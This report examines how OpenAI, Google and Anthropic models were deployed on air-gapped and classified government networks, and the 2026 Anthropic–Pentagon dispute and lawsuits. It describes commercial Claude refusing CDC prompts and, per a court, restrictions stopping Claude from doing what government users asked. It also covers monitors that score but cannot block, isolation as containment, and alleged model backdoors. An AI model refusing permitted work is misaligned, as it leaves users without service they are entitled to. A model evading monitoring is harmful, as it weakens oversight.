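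At Los Alamos, the laboratory's contractor operates the computer that holds o3. OpenAI presumably still owns the model and licenses it to the government, but it can't enforce the licence remotely by switching off a machine on a closed network. It also can't fix faults remotely, because someone would have to carry in the new files. OpenAI and the laboratory did not say in their 2025 announcements who may copy the weights, or whether the laboratory must delete them when the agreement ends.

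OpenAI asked for some influence over how the laboratories use the model. In its January announcement, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for work on nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with clearances. The review could stop a project before it began if OpenAI objected, but only if the laboratory described the project fully. The announcement did not set fixed limits like those OpenAI published for its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

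### Protecting the weights

The armed guards in May 2025 must have been there to protect the model's weights, since the commercial model OpenAI was bringing in presumably contained no nuclear secrets. OpenAI sold access to o3 to the public but never released its weights. A thief who copied them could run o3 without paying and without OpenAI's filters and monitoring, and could remove most of its refusals with further training.

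A developer with this worry would prefer an isolated machine to a connected one. But it would also prefer not to make another copy. Suppose that the chance of theft in a given year is *a* at OpenAI's own data centres and *b* at Los Alamos, and that the two are independent. Then:

P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If, for illustration, *a* is 2% and the second copy is on a connected machine with the same risk, the total risk is almost 4%. If isolation reduces *b* to 0.5%, the total falls to about 2.5%, compared with 2% if there were no second copy. Isolation can remove most of the risk that the second copy adds, but it can't reduce the total below the risk OpenAI already faced.

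The need to protect the weights helps explain why OpenAI delivered them so carefully, but OpenAI sent them to Los Alamos because the laboratory wanted to use the model with classified data, which it couldn't send to OpenAI's ordinary data centres. The laboratory also wrote in August 2025 that the plan had "always" been to move Venado to a secure network. If "always" means since the machine was installed in 2024, the plan is older than the agreement with OpenAI, and the company's wish to protect its weights can't have been the original reason for it. This is the laboratory's own account, given afterwards, but no public statement by OpenAI contradicts it.

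Running OpenAI's models in the Top Secret cloud serves both the company's interest in secrecy and the agencies'. The agencies can use the models on their files, and the weights stay with Microsoft, which already runs them commercially. The only reason Microsoft has given for isolating the cloud is to protect customers' data.

Protecting model weights from theft could become a stronger reason for isolation, including in the developers' own data centres. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US AI developers to have the option of "security level 5", which is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, within three years. Developers have more reason to pay for this protection as their models become more valuable to steal. The choice of safeguards would help show whether a system was isolated to prevent theft or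 to contain the model, because measures against theft concentrate on keeping people away from the weights, while containment also has to limit what the running model can do.

### The four questions

The government's rules for Top Secret data required Microsoft to use an air gap, and the stated reason was the risk of leaks and hacking. Between 2024 and 2026, the models in the Top Secret cloud became much more capable, while the files they worked on stayed at the same classification. Microsoft put GPT-5.2 behind the same kind of air gap as GPT-4 and delivered it sooner after its public release. This supports the stated reason, because an effort to contain the models would probably have led to a stricter barrier or a longer wait for each stronger model. Inside the cloud, the models began by reading files, answering questions and writing code, and Microsoft has since been preparing them to carry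 out longer tasks as agents.

Los Alamos and NNSA said they chose the classified network for national security research. Fear of the model does not seem to have played a part. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, told Vox that people "think we're building Skynet", the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, but that this was not what was happening. Geoff Fairchild of the National Security AI Office said he didn't think he had ever discussed with colleagues the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe. These remarks are weak evidence, because officials showing a reporter around would be unlikely to admit that they feared the model.

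If Vox's dates are correct, the order of events is better evidence that Venado was isolated because of the data it would handle. The model on Venado stayed the same between May and August 2025. The laboratory then wanted to use it on weapons data, so it moved the machine to a classified network, even though this ended other projects.

Public accounts are less clear about what o3 is allowed to do on the network. They describe people asking it questions, and anyone who receives code from it can presumably run that code elsewhere on the network. In these accounts, neither OpenAI nor the laboratory says whether o3 can also start a weapons simulation by itself.

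## Gemini on Google's air-gapped hardware, in the United States and allied countries

A customer can buy a small version of Google's cloud, install it in its own building and run Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, with no internet connection. Google has sold this hardware to several allied governments, whereas OpenAI's models went to US government clouds and a US supercomputer. Google also offers the hardware to private companies, many of which hold no state secrets.

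### How the product works

Google calls the product Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) air-gapped, formerly GDC Hosted. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the installation process. Google surveys the site's space, power and cooling and draws up a design, then a hardware supplier ships the servers already mounted in racks. Staff carry the software in on a portable drive and check its hashes.

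According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation*, the control plane (the software that starts machines, sets permissions and monitors for faults) also runs locally and never needs to connect to Google. Customers can run the system themselves or hire a partner to do so. Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes the system as built to stay disconnected "in perpetuity".

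Gemini runs on graphics chips in these racks, and other programs on the local network send it text, images or audio. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) suggested that customers use retrieval to give the model their own documents.

Two other Google products have similar names. GDC connected also puts Gemini on the customer's site, but Google manages the software over a network link, so a company that says it runs "Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud" may well have a connection to the outside. The GDC air-gapped appliance is a portable machine in a rugged case, meant for places such as a military field post. Google lists translation, speech recognition and text recognition among its functions, but not Gemini.

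### US authorizations

Google obtained its first approvals before it offered Gemini on its air-gapped hardware. At its April 2024 conference, it announced authorization for Secret and Top Secret work by the intelligence agencies, and for Top Secret work by the Pentagon. Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* listed translation, speech and text recognition, and tools for building custom models, but not Gemini.

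By 9 April 2025, Gemini was available on the air-gapped product, according to Shirodkar. Google announced an IL6 authorization on 28 May. Palmer (2025) said in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level* that Gemini was available at both IL6 and Top Secret. The air-gapped version became generally available on 27 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The connected version was still in preview on that date.

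Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which Google last reviewed on 20 April 2026, lists Gemini Pro and the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash among the services with IL6 approval. It doesn't give version numbers for either, so outsiders can't tell from it how far the models on the Secret network lag behind the public versions.

An authorization also doesn't prove that anyone was using the model. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) described Anthropic's Claude as the only AI permitted in classified settings before that spring's agreements. This can't be literally true, because OpenAI's models had authorization for Top Secret work from January 2025 and Google had announced the same for Gemini. It may be a more accurate description of what Pentagon staff used.

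### What the allies bought

In September 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence awarded Google a £400 million contract for a cloud built on the air-gapped product. Google Cloud (2025) promised to keep the ministry's critical data on UK territory and said the platform would let the ministry add Google's AI tools, but did not name Gemini. It also said it would follow JSP 936, the ministry's policy on ethical AI. This commitment is unusual in these announcements because it covers how the AI is used, not only where the data is kept. According to the UK government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*, another purpose of the contract was to share secret information with the United States, so the British cloud will presumably exchange data with American classified systems, even though it has no link to the internet.

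NATO's contract, announced on 24 November 2025, is for a centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where the alliance and Ukraine study the lessons of Russia's invasion. Google Cloud (2025) said the centre would handle classified work on the air-gapped hardware and mentioned AI without naming a model. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025), the air-gapped product includes Gemini and machine translation, though not necessarily everything in the online version. NATO may not have enabled all of the product's features. The deployment is small, since the centre will have at most 74 staff, but it could hold a great deal of Ukrainian combat data.

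The German armed forces ordered two physically separate clouds, one for open data and one for protected data, due by the end of 2027. They apparently chose Google because they manage logistics and administration with software from the German company SAP, which runs only on certain cloud systems, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. The article did not mention Gemini, and tasks such as tracking spare parts don't require a frontier model.

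Singapore is the clearest case of a foreign government using Gemini itself. Its Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, which does technical work for the defence ministry, had earlier agreed to pilot the air-gapped racks for defence and security, according to an introductory guide from Google Cloud. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* lists the centre and two other Singaporean agencies among the customers whose early feedback Google cited when it released Gemini on GDC. It isn't certain that all three used the air-gapped form.

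Australia signed a multi-year agreement on 19 December 2025 for "air-gapped hyperscale cloud capability". The Australian Department of Defence (2025) said AI would help speed up its operations, but kept all specific details confidential. Britain, Germany and Australia have publicly committed to a cloud that can run Gemini, but this does not mean they have deployed the model.

### Secrecy and sovereignty

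Allied governments want these racks partly for secrecy, as US agencies do, and partly for sovereignty, which here means that no foreign company or court can reach their data or switch off their service. Sovereignty is hardly a concern when an American agency buys from an American company. For allied governments, it may matter even for unclassified data, such as a hospital database. An air gap helps with some parts of the problem more than others.

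| What the customer fears | Type of concern | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal secret files over the internet | Secrecy | Blocks the direct route |
| A foreign court orders the supplier to hand over data | Sovereignty | Helps if the supplier has no copy and no staff with access |
| The supplier switches off the service remotely | Sovereignty | Blocks the remote command |
| The supplier stops providing updates, spare parts or new models | Sovereignty | Does not help |

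German politicians argued mainly about the last two rows. Roderich Kiesewetter, a conservative member of parliament, compared the Google cloud to the American F-35 fighter, which depends on the United States for maintenance and updates. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens pointed to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whose email account Microsoft had reportedly blocked after US sanctions. Google's Marianne Janik replied that the German system was a completely sealed-off "Fort Knox" for data. The head of the armed forces' IT company said that its data centres had no direct connection to Google and that staff would check updates before installing them. heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr* reported both sides. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, thought the security risk was minimal because the armed forces would control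 the data, according to osna.fm's *German Military's Google Deal Faces Political Backlash*.

Janik's reply deals with remote access, but Kiesewetter was worried about dependence. In *Informationen zu VergabeBeschG, Cybersicherheit, Sovereign Cloud, AI-Mode*, an email in the German parliament's lobby register, Google went further and wrote that the product can in principle manage without updates. The racks would probably keep running for some time, but staff couldn't fix newly discovered flaws in Google's software without Google's help, and Gemini would slowly become obsolete. An army could tolerate this for months during a political dispute, though probably not for the contract's full ten years.

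In the same email, Google objected to a draft procurement law that would let German buyers consider "digital sovereignty". It argued that its criteria seemed tailored to a very limited range of products. If such a law favours isolated or European systems, an agency might choose one to comply, whatever it thinks of the risk.

Germany's federal administration has also bought an air-gapped cloud from Ionos, a German company. Nordot, a news platform, reported that Ionos won a contract worth about €410 million to build it in the government's own computing centres. The cloud is isolated in much the same way as Google's, but its supplier is subject to German law and politics. Using a German supplier addresses Kiesewetter's objection, but it doesn't provide a frontier model. The administration would have to license one from a developer, perhaps a foreign one, or use an openly available model, which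 no supplier could take back.

Williams announced in *Ultra-secure, air-gapped Google Cloud* that the telecoms group Deutsche Telekom offers to run Google's air-gapped product for German customers through its subsidiary T-Systems. Under this arrangement, a German company handles daily operation, but Google still supplies the technology. According to Breaking Defense, two researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, found "little consensus" within NATO on what makes a cloud sovereign.

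### Private customers, and protection for Gemini's weights

If private companies buy isolated models, some demand exists without any classification law. Google says it designed the air-gapped product for commercial customers as well as public bodies. Its early customers for Gemini on GDC included KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, and Liquid C2, a cloud and security business. In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), the head of Samsung SDS, a Korean IT company, said that running Gemini locally helped predict equipment failures in its manufacturing, avoided delays and protected its intellectual property. Google did not say whether any of these three companies used the air-gapped version or the connected one.

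The evidence about banks is weaker. On 22 April 2026, Cirrascale (2026), a US company that rents out AI hardware, began offering Gemini to businesses in regulated industries, with an optional air gap. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that financial firms were the leading source of demand and that their regulators required them to keep control of their systems. "It's got to be air gap," he said. But VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) names no bank that had bought it, and Driggers predicted that major banks would "finally" do so later in the year. Because he was selling the product, his statements are better evidence of Cirrascale's hopes than of demand from banks.

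Driggers also described how the machine protects the model from the customer. Gemini's weights are held only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The machine uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chips work on it, so even the hardware's owner can't read it. If someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes similar protection for weights and prompts. This protection includes remote attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running so that others can check it. A developer can use such a check to release the key to the weights only to a machine running approved software.

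These measures let Google send Gemini to buildings it doesn't control, but they may conflict with sovereignty. A customer that fears a foreign shutdown would have reason to dislike a machine that loses its model in a power cut and may have to be returned to an American company for repair. Cirrascale's machine must also connect briefly to Google over a private line to load a new version of Gemini. Customers that can't allow this get a replacement server instead. It is unclear whether Google's own air-gapped racks erase the model in the same way.

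### The 2026 agreement and the employees' letter

The Pentagon was already using Gemini on unclassified systems under a $200 million contract with Google. In April 2026 the two sides amended the contract to allow classified use for "any lawful government purpose", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which credited The Information with the original report. The Washington Examiner quoted a clause that gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". A few days after the amendment, the Pentagon named Google among its suppliers of AI for classified use.

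On 27 April, when most staff believed the talks were still going on, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. AFP (2026) reported that more than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. Quartz (2026) quoted the employees' objection to "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, including lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

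The air gap was central to the employees' argument. Google can't see how people use Gemini on an isolated network, so they argued that the only guardrail left would be "trust us", as The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summarized it. Bostrom and others had earlier wanted to isolate AI to protect people outside from the model, but Google's employees thought isolation would prevent outsiders from seeing what people did with it.

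The letter's argument about monitoring is strong, unless Google has cleared staff or logs from inside the network. It is weaker as a case against every classified use, because it would also rule out translating captured documents or checking maintenance records classified Secret. Contract limits and government auditors could also provide some control, although the no-veto clause leaves Google with little power of its own.

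Employees worried mainly about how Gemini would be used, but they also mentioned its behaviour. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) describes a letter in which they said they knew from working on AI that these systems "do make mistakes". A mistake in choosing a military target could kill people even if the officer using Gemini meant to obey the law. They did not suggest that Gemini might try to escape or act against its users, and nobody in the dispute asked for stronger isolation.

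Google's reply addressed only how its AI would be used. By 28 April, the company had already made an agreement and was defending it. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that Google supported a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This position is narrower than the employees'. Under the clause the newspaper quoted, Google could not veto a use that the government considered lawful, even if the company thought it was wrong.

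A similar protest had succeeded in 2018. After employees objected and several resigned, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's leaders did not give in to the 2026 protest.

### Who wanted the isolation, and why

Customers choose isolation when they buy this product from Google. US agencies have little choice because of the rules on Secret and Top Secret data. Britain and NATO cited both secrecy and control over their data, and the dispute in Germany was largely about control. Companies such as Samsung SDS wanted to protect trade secrets and get faster answers, though they may not have had a full air gap.

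Whether Gemini is air-gapped depends on the customer's data, not on the model's capability. Google offers Gemini to the public over the internet and lets GDC customers choose a connected or an air-gapped system. It would not leave them that choice if it had kept Gemini offline because it considered the model dangerous. Google has its own reason to protect the weights, but it does so with encryption and tamper detection, even on connected machines.

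Inside the isolated network, Gemini can power agents as well as answer questions. In April 2026, Sambi announced a system for running agents that write code and analyse data entirely within the customer's boundary. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* had already described agents for workflows, software development and cybersecurity as uses of Gemini's Secret and Top Secret clearances. Each customer decides which files and machines these agents may reach. The Pentagon's agreement allows use for any lawful purpose, and eWeek noted that classified networks support mission planning and weapons targeting.

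## Claude on classified networks, from first deployment to removal

Three companies worked together to put Claude, Anthropic's model, on a network for Secret data. Anthropic supplied the weights, Amazon's AWS supplied the computers, and Palantir supplied the data-analysis software that agencies already used. Claude ran on classified networks from 2024 until about October 2026, when the Pentagon stopped using it after a dispute over how it could use the model.

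### The route through Palantir and Amazon

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform, software that connects a language model to an organization's data. Claude had become available there earlier that month. It ran in an IL6-accredited Palantir environment on AWS. The companies expected agencies to use it to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials make urgent decisions.

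An analyst using this system had no contact with Anthropic. Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude, applied to the Pentagon only indirectly, because the partner companies had agreed to it.

Claude later moved above the Secret classification level. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), an unnamed person familiar with the product said the newer models could operate in Top Secret environments. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance so the company could support classified projects.

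### Claude Gov and its fewer refusals

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025, and Anthropic announced them in June. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) described the models as better at understanding intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and important foreign languages, and as models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

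A refusal is when a model declines a user's request because of its training or added filters. Anthropic did not explain why earlier models had refused. One likely reason is that someone who pastes a Secret report into the public version of Claude may well have stolen it, so some caution makes sense there. On a classified network, where many documents are marked Secret, the same caution would make the model nearly useless.

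The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the issue. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the episode in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), part of the litigation that followed the contract dispute.

The order also describes three layers of protection on commercial Claude: its training, monitoring that can sometimes intervene against harmful use, and the usage policy. Anthropic loosened all three for the government. Claude Gov refuses fewer requests, and its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection.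 That policy had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. Because Claude Gov was trained to refuse fewer requests, Anthropic relied more on a written promise.

### In what sense Anthropic was first

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called the company the "first frontier AI company to deploy our models" on US classified networks. A day later, on 27 February 2026, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it had supported "American warfighters since June 2024".

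Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 went live on a classified network on 2 May 2024, before the June date that Anthropic gives for Claude. The June date may not refer to a classified network. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic put some Claude models on AWS's GovCloud, which handles unclassified work.

| Date | Event | What was first about it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Microsoft runs GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud | Probably the first frontier model on a classified network, though agencies had not yet accredited it |
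| 2024 | Anthropic and the Energy Department evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment | The first such evaluation with a frontier developer, according to Anthropic |
| November 2024 | Claude opens to agencies in Palantir's IL6 environment | Possibly the first frontier model there that agencies could use for everyday work |
| January 2025 | Microsoft announces Top Secret authorization for OpenAI's models | OpenAI's models catch up on approval |
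| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov | The first custom models for national security customers, according to Anthropic |

Anthropic could reply that it was the first *developer* to deploy its own model, since Microsoft didn't develop GPT-4. This is a fine distinction, because Anthropic also relied on other companies. The California court found that Anthropic's role in deployment was limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. Anthropic's better argument is that Microsoft's service didn't get its Top Secret authorization until about two months after Claude became available through Palantir.

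Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) went further and said that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Like the Washington Examiner's similar claim, this more plausibly means that Claude was the only model in use than that it was the only one approved. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later supported that reading when he said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

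### Maven and the operations of 2026

Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. Maven combines information from many classified sources to help staff find and prioritize targets. It grew out of Project Maven, the programme that Google employees protested against in 2018.

Two named officials have largely confirmed that Claude was part of Maven. In March 2026, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in the system because of new Pentagon guidance (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*). In September, Michael told reporters that the Maven work had moved to other models.

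The evidence for Claude's use in particular operations is weaker. McNamee, writing for the news site Capital Brief in March 2026, relayed a Washington Post report that Claude remained a key part of the US campaign in Iran. The Post's anonymous sources said Maven was providing targeting and target priorities in real time. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had also used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. NPR repeated that report in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) but said it had not confirmed it.

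Court documents give firmer evidence that Claude was involved in an overseas operation, although they don't identify it. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in "warfighting systems" during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. It is unclear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the job itself. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

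Amodei has also listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude at the Pentagon and other agencies. He had direct knowledge of the contracts but was arguing for Claude's value to the military, and Anthropic couldn't see what users typed. His list is therefore good evidence of why agencies obtained Claude, but weaker evidence of how much they relied on it.

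### What Claude could reach inside

Claude's access on a classified network depended on the data and tools that Palantir and its customers connected to it. In Maven, Claude could access information drawn from a very large store of classified data. Anthropic said in July 2025 that partners such as Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows", so the model's output could be used in the next step of a task as well as to answer an analyst's question.

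Claude can also act as an agent when given the right tools. According to Anthropic's complaint, the defense tasks Claude can complete autonomously include complex software projects for offensive and defensive cyber operations. The complaint does not identify which of these tasks the Pentagon ran on classified networks, and no public account lists the permissions Claude had there.

There is no public evidence that anyone connected Claude directly to a weapon. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals gave a hypothetical example of what the technology could do, in which Claude would identify an object as a military target, decide that it met the criteria for attack, and launch a strike.

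Claude's mistakes in Maven could have effects outside the network even without such a connection. If the model ranked the wrong building as a target and an officer accepted the ranking, the mistake would leave the air-gapped network through the officer's order.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. It later demanded the same term for every use of Claude, including on classified networks.

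Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that operate without human oversight. Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from early December 2025. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts, which made a special arrangement for Anthropic harder to justify.

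Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

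Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. The two sides were still exchanging drafts on 4 March, when Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

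### The arguments for and against the two bars

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human oversight, and the company had not trained or tested it to do so. Claude can state false things confidently, and it may answer the same question differently if asked twice. As a hypothetical example, a model that misidentifies one object in 200 would make about ten mistakes in 2,000 decisions. If a human reviewer caught nine, one would remain, whereas an autonomous weapon could act on all ten. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might eventually be vital to national defense and offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable.

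The argument about surveillance was that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and people would take a very long time to combine millions of them, but a model could assemble them into a detailed picture of the life of every person in the data. If this is already lawful, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would do little to prevent it.

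Hegseth's main objection was that a private company should not hold a veto over military operations. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an unnamed senior official also raised a practical difficulty, saying that the two bars covered a considerable gray area and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate individual uses with Anthropic. In missile defense, for example, interceptors may have to launch within seconds, so a person might approve the system in advance without approving each shot, and it isn't obvious whether the weapon would then count as fully autonomous.

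Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to telephone in real time to request an exception in such cases. If he described the proposal accurately, a commander would have had good reason to dislike it.

In upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, the D.C. Circuit also noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The court reasoned that, after the question about the overseas operation, the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would perform as needed. This argument would be stronger if the refusals had come from Claude Gov on a classified network, but the CDC episode, which the government's briefs in California repeatedly cited, involved the commercial model. Anthropic maintained that, as far as it knew, the two prohibitions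 had not affected any government mission.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) made a different argument for the Pentagon, that federal law already prohibits mass surveillance of citizens and Pentagon policy already restricts autonomous weapons. But if existing rules fully covered both uses, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting contractual bars on them. The purchased records suggest that the law permits something many people would call mass surveillance. The Pentagon can also change its weapons policy on its own, whereas changing a contract would require both sides to agree.

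The Pentagon had the better argument about ambiguity, because unclear limits are hard to apply in combat. An air gap makes the problem worse, since the supplier can't see the case it would be judging. Anthropic's argument was stronger on the "all lawful uses" term, which doesn't address whether a model is reliable enough for a lawful task. The Pentagon could judge reliability through its own testing, and it was free to choose another supplier. Amodei accepted this and repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

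None of these arguments was about the air gap. Anthropic did not ask to monitor its customer through a connection to the classified network. The Pentagon did not propose to isolate Claude more strictly. Michael warned that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors", but his remedy was to remove it. Anthropic's doubts about reliability were closer to the old worry about AI in a box, since they concerned what the model itself might do. But the company wanted human oversight of the model's decisions, which an air gap doesn't provide.

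### Moving to other models

Hegseth allowed six months for the transition. On 5 March 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September. Some offices acted sooner. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic within days of Trump's announcement.

Removing Claude was harder than deleting its weights from a server because Maven and other systems depended on the model. Before a new version of Claude went into use, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. A replacement from another developer presumably needed at least as much testing. Staff may also have had to rewrite instructions they had tailored to Claude.

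The Pentagon missed its deadline. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks.

Michael also told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was defending the change, so his remarks are weak evidence about which model was best. He argued more persuasively that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often.

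The removal was apparently complete by early October. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing a BBC report of 5 October, wrote that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. It attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. On 20 October, the Spanish news site Qué! also reported a delay of more than a month in *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), but its headline called the delay unexplained.

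The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, may be an exception. The California court cited news reports that the agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April 2026, while the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude. It is unclear whether the agency had stopped using Mythos by October.

### Why Claude was isolated

Claude ran on isolated networks because the Pentagon's rules require them for Secret and Top Secret data. Anthropic and Palantir focused their 2024 announcement on those rules, presenting IL6 accreditation as proof of strict security. They didn't suggest that Claude needed to be contained, and Anthropic was selling the same Claude 3 and 3.5 models to the public over the internet.

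Claude's replacement is evidence that the networks were isolated to protect classified data, not to contain the model. The Pentagon replaced Claude, which it had formally called a risk, with other models, but the data was still secret, so the work stayed on classified networks. If the Pentagon had isolated those networks to contain Claude, it would have had to reconsider the isolation when Claude was removed.

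Inside the network, Claude could search classified data and help choose targets, and the contract allowed offensive cyber operations. The two prohibitions were the main written limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could know whether anyone had violated them.

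## What the courts found about control of a model on a classified network

Anthropic sued in two federal courts after the Pentagon excluded it. Both cases depended partly on what a developer can do to a model after delivering it to a classified network. The courts reached opposite results in August and September 2026, disagreeing more about the law than about the technology.

### Two designations under two laws

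After the contract talks over "all lawful uses" broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic received notice of both designations on 4 March 2026. Congress passed both laws to protect government computers from sabotage but defined the risk differently in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
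| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
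| Which court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. In its 2012 instructions on the law, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

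Section 4713 covers information technology more broadly. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), when Congress passed the law, it had in mind the recent examples of the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which the government had publicly used section 4713.

Under either law, Hegseth had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Section 4713 normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before the decision, but Hegseth skipped this step, citing an urgent national security interest.

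Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the related orders. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

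### Whether a developer can reach a delivered model

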